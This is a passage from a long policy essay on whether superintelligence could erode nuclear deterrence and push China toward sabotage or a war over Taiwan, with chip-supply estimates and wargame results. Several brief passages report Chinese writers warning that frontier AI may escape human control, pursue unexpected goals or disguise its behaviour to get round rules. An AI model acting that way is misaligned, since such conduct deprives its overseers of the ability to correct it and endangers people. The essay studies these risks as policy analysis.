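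Pimpale replies that production costs also include a lot of hidden mental work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for testing and design. This makes a large fall in costs more plausible, but engineers would still have to run physical tests, and factories would still have to build tens of thousands of machines.

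*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes, much as Pimpale does, that nuclear weapons protect a state without comparable AI only for a while. China seems unlikely to be such a state soon, though, because its best public models are only months behind the American ones. A lag of months would matter little in a construction project that took ten years, and China has more factories than the United States. China could also see thousands of new satellites going up. The danger is greater if the United States gets so far ahead that China can't adapt in time, which would probably require an intelligence explosion.

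Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, so a first strike could kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. If so, moral objections might restrain a future president less than they restrained American leaders in the 1940s. But the president would still be risking the lives of everyone in the largest American cities on an untested plan.

### Could superintelligence do something nobody has thought of?

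All these estimates depend on people being able to roughly foresee what AI will be able to do. Rendall and colleagues doubt this. They compare people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A gorilla might think of strength and teeth, but would never think of a rifle. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point by including "unknown unknowns" in their list of possible superweapons.

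One problem with this objection is that nobody can refute it. Fearon says that if people may credit AI with any power that physics allows, the only sensible policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, immediately. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people who control nuclear weapons, though several other problems might then be worse than the loss of deterrence.

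The gorilla comparison is strongest as a warning against certainty about the distant future. It is less useful for thinking about the next few years, when even a superintelligence would need sensors, missiles and people to carry out its plans. A method that relied on equipment the United States already had would be an exception. For example, Winter-Levy notes that AI might suddenly get much better at interpreting data that American satellites and listening stations already collect. China would see no new satellites or factories and might not know that its launchers had become easier to find.

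### Fear of losing the deterrent

China might therefore become vulnerable without knowing it, or wrongly believe that it was vulnerable. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI capable of reliably finding submarines might erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. Washington would struggle to calm such fears even if they were groundless, because it can't show Beijing all the limits of its AI.

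In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Brundage warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. In peacetime, this fear could give China a reason to sabotage American AI, and Pimpale thinks the sabotage would have to come early, before the United States had trained the systems that mattered. But China could also respond by building more launchers and decoys, which would be much safer than attacking a nuclear power, and its present build-up gives it a head start. China would have a strong motive to attack only if it thought the United States could overcome these defences faster than China could add them.

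Some of the defensive steps carry their own risks. Launching on warning makes a false alarm more dangerous, and letting junior officers fire without orders makes an unauthorised launch more likely. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI makes it more likely to succeed, and he worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

In such a crisis, the two governments could draw opposite conclusions from the same numbers. If American weapons had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of China's 300 launchers, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one survived, which would give an American president strong reason not to attack. A Chinese leader would expect to have about three launchers left, and American missile defences could intercept the missiles they fired. That leader might decide to launch first for fear of an American attack,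 even though the president would not have dared to order one.

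## Does Beijing expect AI to leave it behind?

A Chinese leader who launched first in a crisis or ordered sabotage in peacetime would be acting on a belief about American AI. If Beijing sees AI as just another useful industry, an American lead is a nuisance. That lead becomes a reason to use force only if Chinese leaders think it is about to become enormous and that they won't be able to close it.

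Nobody outside the leadership knows what it thinks. Politburo discussions are secret, and Xi Jinping does not give candid interviews. Xi's speeches and the state's formal plans are probably the best public evidence, because officials build careers on carrying them out. Spending is nearly as good, since it is expensive to fake. Articles in Party journals show what the Party lets people say. Military researchers and company heads know more about the technology, but they also need to win funding and investment. Western inferences about Beijing's beliefs are the weakest evidence, though they have shaped much of the American debate.

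The public evidence is also biased toward confidence, because a Chinese author who wrote that the country was about to fall hopelessly behind would struggle to publish it. Public confidence is therefore less informative than public alarm.

### Speeches, plans and money

In April 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xi told the Politburo that China must seize the decisive opportunity in AI and win the advantage. According to the Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, Xi gave equal weight to frontier breakthroughs and wide deployment. Jamestown also thinks an earlier Xi speech presupposed an ambition to build AGI, but that inference is a stretch because the speech was about theory and key technologies and Xi did not use the term.

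Translation makes Beijing's views on AI harder to interpret. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to take *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously. The phrase is the usual Chinese for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that can do many things.

Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research institute for information technology, describes Xi's position in a May 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. Xi has chaired two Politburo study sessions on AI, and he calls its development a strategic question that affects whether China can seize the opportunities of a new technological revolution. The fear here is of missing an opportunity, which is much milder than a fear of conquest. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo, according to a commentary by the state news agency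 Xinhua. The remark was plainly aimed at the United States, but Xi was speaking to foreign guests and had a new international AI organisation to promote.

China's main AI programme, AI Plus, aims to spread the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, in fields from factories to public services. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026) that Xi sees AI as something that helps a huge number of industries. Americans tend to ask whether each new result means AGI is close. Sheehan thinks China's political leaders do not start from the conclusion that it is, though they now care about AI far more than about any other technology.

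If AI matters mainly once it has spread through the economy, a rival who gets a better model six months earlier gains little. But AI Plus is a sensible policy for a country short of advanced chips, whatever its leaders believe about superintelligence. DigiChina's *Forum* points out that the new five-year plan, which runs to 2030, is the first since the United States and its partners restricted those chips.

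China's spending on AI is hard to interpret as a sign of what Beijing expects. In 2024 the Chinese state set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Early the next year the technology company Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company together planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025 alone. A government that expected to lose its independence to American superintelligence would presumably try to spend more than China has. But China could not freely buy the best chips, which may explain some of the gap.

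### The "intelligence explosion" article

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, signed by Qing Yuan. It says frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. It also says advanced AI agents show signs of continuous self-improvement, which makes their limits hard to predict.

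*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post that collects Chinese and foreign reactions, reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers understood the key phrase as "intelligence burst", a looser term that need not mean AI improving AI. The post adds that some may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

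There are good reasons not to read too much into the warning. It is one sentence in a long article, most of which deals with deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, slow international rule-making and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing attacks unnamed countries for imposing export controls, and proposes that governments first cooperate on uncontroversial matters such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The article does not call for slower development or say that China is behind. It also gives no office or title for Qing. By comparison, Manoj's *deep dive into qiushis latest edition* describes an issue that opened with Xi's own speech to the Politburo on future industries. On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning word for word in a shorter piece. Evidently nobody had ordered the editors to drop it, but the reprint adds no independent support for Qing's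 view.

Qing fears that AI will escape everyone's control, whereas the case for an early military move requires Chinese leaders to fear that Washington will control it. Both fears start from an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to treat that idea as science fiction, but Qing's article shows that the Party's own press no longer does. However, a Chinese leader who thought the Americans would lose control of their AI would have less reason to fear it as an American weapon. That leader might still want to stop it through talks or sabotage.

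Others had raised the subject before Qing. Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks of AI escaping control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In January, a *People's Daily* dialogue asked why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In November, Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a security centre under the industry ministry, wrote in *Guangming Daily*, another official newspaper, that society needs only the kind of AGI it can govern. Fan doubted that developers could build AGI first and make it safe later, because a model might disguise its behaviour or find ways round the rules.

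Other officials seem more worried about what people could do with AI. In September 2026, China rejected American warnings of extinction from AI as "fearmongering" (The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, 2026). That month the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described AI as an immediate risk to political stability and the Party's hold on power (The News International, *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party*, 2026). The obvious response to that fear is tighter control at home.

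In an April essay for *Qiushi*, Chen also listed the technology contest among great powers as one of six kinds of threat to China. He pointed to the use of AI in the American and Israeli war with Iran to analyse intelligence, recognise targets and support decisions. The research firm Trivium China (2026) thinks the war badly frightened Beijing. If so, Beijing was frightened by AI that already exists and that China can also build.

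Even the use of the word "superintelligence" by Chinese officials has become weak evidence of what Beijing expects from AI. In September, President Trump began to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and China's foreign ministry said it respected the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). A Chinese diplomat who now uses the phrase with Americans may be doing so only out of politeness.

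### What the companies expect

The heads of Chinese companies talk about advanced AI much more boldly than officials do. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026 shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is set on building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Thompson that Moonshot, another leading laboratory, has the same goal. Some companies also discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps build better AI. Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this area.

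According to the LessWrong post, these companies seem "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to match people but do not plan for AI far beyond them. If so, an early military move would be less likely. AGI would be a very valuable product if several companies in both countries reached it within months of one another, but the frightening case is one country getting superintelligence alone. Alibaba is at least one large exception. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

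Chinese researchers also tend to expect a slower route to AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whose essay Thompson quotes, finds that they expect it to come through robots learning from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to expect a sudden explosion in software. Qian suspects that each side's view reflects what it already has, since China is strong in robotics and the United States has more chips. Leaders who shared the Chinese researchers' view would not think they had only a short time to act, but they would be badly unprepared if the Americans turned out to be right.

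How much of this reaches Xi is unclear. He met Liang and other business leaders in February 2025, but a founder raising money has a strong incentive to promise the most ambitious technology possible. Outside observers disagree even about the same evidence. Chorzempa calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement seriously, while Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

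American talk about AI may influence Beijing. Sheehan told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said everything would be over if the United States lost AI to China. Sheehan says nuclear specialists have great trouble accepting the underlying claim that superintelligence would wipe out a rival's nuclear and cyber forces. But a Chinese official who heard it from a US cabinet member might reasonably ask what Washington planned to do if it won the AI race.

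### "Intelligentised" warfare and the lesson of AlphaGo

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, divides modern warfare into three stages. Mechanised forces rely on tanks, ships and aircraft. "Informatised" forces connect these through networks and use precision weapons. "Intelligentised" forces use AI throughout, to find targets, direct drone swarms, suggest plans to commanders and influence how the enemy thinks. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligentised war was on the horizon.

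AI could transform war without AGI, and a PLA article predicting such a change may not mention superintelligence. Western writers who count such articles as evidence of a race to AGI are reading too much into them.

The PLA's interest in AI grew sharply after March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at the board game Go. Players surround territory over many moves, and strategists have long compared the game to war. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the standard early study of Chinese military AI, reports that PLA thinkers took the match as proof that AI could handle the kind of planning commanders do. Some expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, when combat would move too fast for human minds to follow.

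Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao, which found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power and saw what private firms could do as "an extension of state capabilities". They made this connection even though DeepMind was based in London and had built a program to play a board game. The private ownership of OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore unlikely to reassure them.

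Not every Chinese writer sees the companies as obedient, though. In a September 2026 piece for a Beijing reading club, Zhou Li cites reports that American forces used generative AI to choose targets in Iran, but also notes that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Zhou concludes that the American government is deeply divided over who controls AI. This view is closer to the truth, and it might also reassure Beijing more, since a government that quarrels with its best laboratories would find it harder to turn a breakthrough into power quickly.

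Chinese defence experts are often pessimistic about their own military. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviews dozens of Chinese journal articles and finds their authors worried about problems including poor data, sensors and communications. Censors allowed these concerns to be published, so they deserve some weight, even if some of the authors were also asking for money. But a country can work on such problems for years, and the authors were not predicting that an American AI system would soon leave China defenceless.

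### Why follow instead of fight?

If Beijing is content to be a fast follower, as Mueller suggests in Kreps and colleagues, it may have no reason to stop American AI. The Americans would pay for the failed experiments. China would learn from published research, American products, returning engineers and spies, and then use its factories to spread the technology.

China has succeeded as a fast follower before. Americans made the first practical solar cell in 1954, and China now makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. Chorzempa says Chinese AI laboratories also see themselves as fast followers. They expect American companies to work out how to keep powerful AI secure and under control, and hope to copy the answers.

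An attack would make copying American AI much harder. After a serious act of sabotage, American laboratories would publish less, watch their Chinese employees more closely and tighten their networks. Washington would probably cut off whatever chips it still sold. Hackers who damaged a laboratory might also lose a hidden route into it that could have supplied secrets for years. Mueller therefore thinks espionage would be Beijing's priority.

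Some Chinese scholars doubt that the American lead is worth much. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di compares the AI boom to the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s, and likens China's free, open models to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside" because they win over developers and poorer countries first. Jiang Yuhao argues that American productivity gains have hardly spread beyond data centres and software, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Anyone who believed this would wait for the bubble to burst. Mueller adds that Beijing may doubt Washington's ability to control and use an AGI built by a private laboratory.

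Recent results give China reason to think it can keep up. Zhou notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in an independent ranking in July 2026, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and concludes that the gap with the United States keeps narrowing. Beijing also lets Chinese companies give away the weights of their current models, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought the next model might decide China's future.

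Following the leader in AI depends on access to what the leader builds. If American laboratories kept their best models for their own research, Chinese engineers could no longer test those models or train their own on their outputs. Knowing that something was possible would still help, as knowing that an atomic bomb worked helped Soviet physicists after Hiroshima, but China would have to do much more of the work itself.

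Following could also fail because a small lead may grow into a large one, as Patell and Guest note. Suppose AI's abilities, on some measure, double every four months and China is eight months behind. American models are then four times as capable as Chinese ones. If AI research speeds up until abilities double every month, the same eight-month lag makes American models 256 times as capable. China's research might speed up too once its own models were good enough, but the gap would remain very large until then. Stealing the American models could close the gap if China had enough chips to run them, and Rendall and colleagues cite writers who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

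So fast following works well while progress is steady but fails in the case that could justify a war. Beijing may be sincerely content with the strategy today and still panic if it stops working. Mueller compares this to Japan's decision to go to war in 1941, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders might feel the same desperation if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI. Patell and Guest suggest that, instead of attacking, frightened governments might develop AI more recklessly to keep up.

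### Is time on China's side?

In January 2021 Xi told senior officials that time and momentum were on China's side. Officials often say more bluntly that the East is rising and the West is declining. If Xi believes this, he has reason to be patient.

Official statements are less optimistic about the near future. In 2022 Xi told the Party to prepare for "dangerous storms", and in March 2023 he accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing, encircling and suppressing China. Writing on AI is similarly mixed. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study by *Qiushi* staff and a state research institute, says that China has joined the first tier of AI powers and has reached a critical window. The word "window" suggests that the opportunity could close, but Chinese planners use it so often that it may not mean much.

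The American scholars Hal Brands and Michael Beckley think China has less time than it claims. In *Danger Zone* (2022), they argue that the most dangerous country is one that has risen quickly and can see its rise ending. It has large ambitions and the strength to challenge others, but no longer expects its position to improve. Their examples include Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941. They think China has reached that point because its workforce is shrinking, its debts are large, its growth has slowed and its neighbours are arming against it. They expected the danger to be greatest in the 2020s.

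If they are right, an American breakthrough in AI would give China another reason to act soon. Chinese leaders who already thought their country was peaking might expect its military strength to decline if they waited, much as Japanese planners in 1941 expected their oil reserves to run down.

Oriana Skylar Mastro and Derek Scissors disputed the thesis in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022, arguing that China's power, especially its military power, had not peaked, so Beijing could wait. China's growing navy and nuclear arsenal support their argument. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, argued in the same magazine in 2024 that the question is whether Chinese leaders think their country has peaked, and that they do not. In 2023 Fravel found little sign that China starts conflicts abroad to distract people from trouble at home. That weakens one popular argument for why a slow economy would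 lead to war, though Brands and Beckley do not rely on it.

The historical record is mixed as well. The Soviet economy stalled in the 1970s and 1980s. Moscow invaded Afghanistan in 1979 but later gave up its empire in eastern Europe without fighting the United States for it. China has not started a major war since *Danger Zone* appeared, though the decade has three years left.

AI could also make a peaking China less anxious. Robots and software could replace some retiring workers, which is part of the appeal of AI Plus. If Chinese leaders believe this, they may expect China's best years to be still ahead, even if American models are slightly better.

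### Signs of a change of mind

The evidence for what Beijing believes now is very indirect, so it would help outsiders to know what they would see if those beliefs changed. Each likely sign has an innocent explanation, so several together would be much stronger evidence than any one alone.

| Sign | Why it would matter | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Xi says that one country could use superintelligence to dominate the rest | Officials would have to act on it | Beijing wants support for limits on American AI |
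| The state pools the leading laboratories' chips in one project | China would be giving up some adoption to reach the frontier | Chips are scarce |
| Companies stop publishing their best models | Beijing may see the weights as military secrets | The companies want more revenue |
| Officials privately warn Washington about a particular AI project | China has warned before using force in the past | A bluff |
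| Nuclear forces disperse or go on higher alert | Leaders may fear losing their deterrent | An exercise or a quarrel over something else |

The Qiushi article is a weak version of the first sign. It shows concern about an intelligence explosion, but it was written by someone with no stated office and does not claim that the United States would use such an explosion to rule the world.

If Beijing did come to expect AI to leave it behind, it would probably start with a crash programme to build more AI, since that is safer than attacking a nuclear power. Even that response might take a while. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, 16 months passed before China published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Beijing could move faster in an emergency, but an intelligence explosion as quick as the one in Bostrom's toy model would be nearly over in 16 months.

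## Would AI change the timing of a move against Taiwan?

If Beijing decided to use force because of AI, Taiwan would be the most likely target. China already claims the island and has spent decades building the forces to take it. Taiwan's factories also make most of the advanced chips that American AI runs on. It is the only place where China could set back American AI while also pursuing one of its oldest aims.

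China has so many other reasons to want Taiwan that AI could hardly be the sole cause of a war there, but AI could affect when one starts. A leadership that would otherwise have moved in 2035, or kept putting it off, might move in 2028 if it thought it was losing its chance. It might wait longer if it thought AI would help China more.

### Where the chips come from

Nvidia, AMD and most other American companies that design AI chips have them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Taiwan has more than 78 per cent of the world's foundry business, according to *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), a guide by Taiwan's representative in Singapore. Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at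 92 per cent in 2021, though new plants abroad have probably lowered it a little since.

A finished chip then needs packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of fast memory (mostly made in South Korea), and another company builds it into a server. Much of this work also happens in Taiwan. In a 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Sherry Hsiao points out that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system depends on 150 Taiwanese suppliers.

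Washington wants more of this work done in the United States. TSMC is investing $165 billion in Arizona, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Its first plant there began volume production in late 2024. Within a year, the plant was making wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, which still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC has planned to open a second, more advanced plant in 2027 and a third by the end of the decade. Amkor, an American packaging company, expects to start work in Arizona in 2028. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but neither had won much AI business from TSMC by early 2026. TSMC's first plant in Japan makes older types of chips, as will the one it is building in Germany.

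President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029. Hsiao doubts that the Arizona plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI race reaches a decisive stage, partly because they are short of workers and water. Stimson also expects Taiwan to keep making most advanced chips for the foreseeable future.

### Cutting off the supply

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that economic power could come to depend mainly on AI chips, because a country with more of them can run more AI workers. They want the United States to make its own chips so it no longer depends on Taiwan. They don't predict that China will attack the island to stop the chips, but their argument suggests a motive. If economic power depends on chips, and most of America's come from an island about 130 kilometres off the Chinese coast, cutting off the supply looks like an easy way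 to hold the United States back.

China could do this without landing troops. The PCH191 rocket launcher, one of China's most numerous weapons against Taiwan, has a range of 280 kilometres (Erickson 2026, *Latest Pentagon Report*). That is enough to reach most of TSMC's plants from the mainland, and chip factories are so delicate that even a short power cut can ruin the wafers inside.

A blockade would work more slowly. AI chips are light enough to export by air, so warships alone wouldn't stop them. But Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and keeps less than two weeks' worth of natural gas, its main source of electricity. The government could save power for TSMC by cutting off homes and other factories, though not indefinitely.

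Firing rockets at the factories would be an odd way to pursue unification, since China would face most of the consequences of a war without gaining the island. A blockade fits Beijing's existing aims better, because it would also pressure Taiwan's government to negotiate.

### Do export controls make war cheaper for China?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. In November 2024 it also told TSMC to stop making such chips for Chinese customers. The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks this is dangerous, because China has good reason to leave TSMC alone as long as it relies on the company. If China can't buy TSMC's best chips, he argues, it would lose little from TSMC's destruction and would gain on the United States. He would sell China the chips and restrict the machines instead.

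In the model of preventive war, export controls lower c, the cost of fighting. The Trump administration's decision in December 2025 to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 would raise it again, because TSMC makes that chip too.

Thompson's argument is sound for AI chips, but those chips are only a small part of what China would lose in a war. The controls don't cover most of the ordinary chips that Chinese factories put in phones, cars and washing machines. China spent more on imported chips than on imported oil in 2024, two years after the controls began. A war would cut off far more than chips. China, including Hong Kong, did $263.7 billion of trade with Taiwan in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

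A 2022 study for the American chip industry found that a blockade of Taiwan could cut American economic output by 11 per cent and China's by 16 per cent, according to a summary of *New York Times* reporting on Finviz, a financial website. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a full war would cost China nearly 17 per cent and the United States about 7 per cent. Both estimates are guesses about unprecedented conditions, but in both China loses more than the United States. Even if export controls spared China a percentage point or two of that loss, war would still be ruinous.

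### How long would a halt delay American AI?

The case for cutting off chips depends on how much time China would gain. A rough estimate needs only a few assumptions. Set America's installed AI computing power at 100 on the day Taiwanese production stops, and suppose that:

- Without the halt, installed computing power would double every eight months. The research group Epoch AI has published estimates of seven and ten months for similar measures of the world's AI chips.
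- Three months' worth of chips have already left Taiwan and are in warehouses or half-built data centres.
- Arizona, Samsung and Intel together supply 10 per cent of the old flow of chips in the first year and 30 per cent in the second.
- Existing data centres keep running and no chips wear out.

At the start, the United States is adding about 8.7 units a month. After a year-long halt, it has its original 100 units, plus 26 from chips already on the way and 10 from other suppliers, for a total of 136. Without the halt, it would have had 283. It would normally have reached 136 in 3.6 months, so the halt puts it 8.4 months behind.

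| Length of halt | Computing power with the halt | Without the halt | Delay in computing power | Delay in AI if chips drive half of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 131 | 168 | 2.9 months | 1.4 months |
| 12 months | 136 | 283 | 8.4 months | 4.2 months |
| 24 months | 168 | 800 | 18.0 months | 9.0 months |

The last column also includes AI progress from better algorithms, assuming researchers keep finding them at the usual rate with far fewer chips than they expected. That is optimistic because researchers need chips for experiments, so the true delay would probably fall between the last two columns.

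American laboratories could also protect their research by serving fewer customers. If they used 20 per cent of the country's AI chips for research and training, and the government raised that to 40 per cent, the computing power for that work would double, a gain equal to eight months of normal growth. That would offset almost all of the damage to research from a year-long halt. Businesses that depended on AI would suffer badly, but the race to superintelligence might hardly slow down.

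More American factories would offer limited help. If plants outside Taiwan could supply half of the old flow from the first day, a year-long halt would still put computing power 5.3 months behind, instead of 8.4. The delay would shrink by less than half because the United States would also lose the growth in supply that it had been counting on.

A halt would hurt America's position only if China's computing power kept growing. If the United States starts with 75 units of computing power and China with 15, roughly their shares in May 2025, a two-year halt would leave the United States with 126. China would reach 120 if its computing power kept doubling every eight months, but only 42 if it doubled every 16 months. The slower rate seems closer to what China could manage during a war, with no chips from Taiwan and probably no foreign chipmaking machines.

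If fighting destroyed TSMC's plants, the halt would last much longer than two years, because new chip factories take so long to build. China might then eventually overtake the United States, but it would first have to survive the war, and the United States would have strong reason to put its remaining chips to military use.

A cut-off does very little in its first six months, because the chips already installed keep working. If Beijing waited for clear signs of an intelligence explosion, American laboratories would by then be improving their AI mainly through software, on chips they already had. To do much good, a cut-off would have to begin a year or more earlier, when Chinese leaders would be much less sure that the breakthrough was coming. Bas and Coe's models suggest that this uncertainty is usually a reason to hold off.

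A delay alone is also worth little. In the earlier example, stopping the shift in power was worth up to four years of the whole stake, but delaying it by one year was worth at most nine-tenths of a single year's stake. A one-year delay could justify a covert operation, but not a war over Taiwan, unless China could use the extra year to catch up.

### Could China capture the factories instead?

An invasion would look more attractive if China could take over TSMC's plants and run them, but it almost certainly couldn't. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force", because the plants depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. The most important machines come from one Dutch company, ASML, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable them remotely. The engineers might flee or refuse to work. Even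 if the plants survived intact, they would soon run short of chemicals and spare parts.

Beijing does not seem to be counting on capturing Taiwan's chip factories. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having their advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. Hsiao argues that the rule would make no sense if Xi wanted the island for its factories. She concludes that the AI race is changing Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, since China wanted the island long before large language models existed.

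The proposed rule also gives Beijing a reason to wait. China's own chipmakers are well behind TSMC, largely because they can't buy ASML's best machines, but they are improving. If China attacked now, it would lose supplies it still needs, whereas in ten years it might need them much less. An attack would then do China less harm, so this reason to wait is reassuring about the next few years but less so about the 2030s.

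American progress in chipmaking also gives China reasons both to hurry and to wait. Taiwanese people sometimes call their chip industry a "silicon shield" because it gives the United States a strong reason to defend them. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) suggests that closer cooperation on AI chips could strengthen the shield. Goldstein (2026) warns of the risk to the United States in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*. As production moves to Arizona, a blockade would do less damage to American AI, so a Chinese leader who mainly wanted to slow American AI would have to hurry. But Washington would also have less reason to fight for Taiwan, so it would be better to wait if the leader's goal were Taiwan itself.

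### Would Taiwan be harder to take later?

AI may also change the fighting. If it favours defenders, as Fearon expects, an invasion fleet would be especially exposed during the hours it takes to cross open water. Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, plans to deter an attack partly with thousands of low-cost air and sea drones, according to The Washington Times (2026). In August 2026 Taiwan's legislature passed a six-year, US$7.3 billion budget for drones and other unmanned systems (Ha, *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026*). If these drone plans work, the early 2030s will be a worse time to invade than 2027 or 2028.

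But Taiwan will spend only about $1.2 billion a year on these systems, and China can build far more drones. It could use them to find Taiwan's missile launchers, wear down its air defences or hunt the boats that Paparo wants to send against the landing ships. AI might make the strait more dangerous for both sides without helping either control it.

In most other ways the balance is moving towards China, so a leader who looked only at ships and missiles would be in no hurry. China's annual spending on military equipment has overtaken America's, according to a consultancy cited in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (December 2026). Erickson notes that the Pentagon expects China to have nine aircraft carriers by 2035, up from three. China has also built large assault ships and mobile piers. These, along with constant military activity near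 the island, have improved its ability to blockade or invade Taiwan with little warning, according to *Taiwan* (2025) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which called for a Manhattan Project for AGI.

### What an invasion would cost

The best-known public estimates come from war games at CSIS. *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, describes 24 plays of a Chinese invasion set in 2026. In most of them, Taiwan, the United States and Japan stopped China from conquering the island, but all sides suffered terrible losses. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers, 10 to 20 other large warships and about 3,200 troops in three weeks. China lost roughly 10,000 troops, 155 combat aircraft and 138 major ships, and tens of thousands of its soldiers became prisoners. China took the island in a game where Taiwan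 fought alone.

These results depend on the designers' rules, which left out nuclear weapons and assumed that Taiwan's army would fight, that Japan would let American aircraft use its bases, and that the United States would join in quickly. *Confronting Armageddon* (2024) describes a later set of 15 games that allowed nuclear weapons. The pressure to use them was greatest when a Chinese team's invasion was failing and the players feared for the Party's hold on power. Three of the games ended in large-scale nuclear war.

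A blockade looks less risky, but *Lights Out?* (2025), CSIS's report on its blockade wargames, concludes that it is not a low-cost, low-risk option for China. In the games, Taiwan ran out of natural gas in about ten days and coal in about seven weeks, so China could cause great hardship. But once American or Taiwanese ships began escorting convoys, people were killed, and some of the games grew into wider wars.

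None of these games gave either side a large advantage in AI. A big American lead might make China's prospects worse than in the games, and Chinese leaders who expected such a lead would then want to act before it emerged. But the games usually ended in a Chinese defeat even without one. Chinese leaders would choose those odds only if they thought waiting was very dangerous.

### The 2027 goal

American fears about timing centre on 2027, the hundredth anniversary of the PLA. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the region, warned Congress that China could threaten Taiwan within six years. Officials still call this period the "Davidson window". American officials believe Xi told his forces to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027, though China has never publicly confirmed this.

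An order to be ready does not mean that China plans to attack. Erickson explains that the Pentagon breaks the goal into three abilities: winning a war over Taiwan at acceptable cost, deterring or limiting American intervention, and keeping American allies from joining in. General Ronald Clark, the US Army's commander in the Pacific, said in October 2026 that his forces were still working towards 2027, but he described it as a deadline for being prepared and not a forecast of war, according to ChinaTechNews' *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026).

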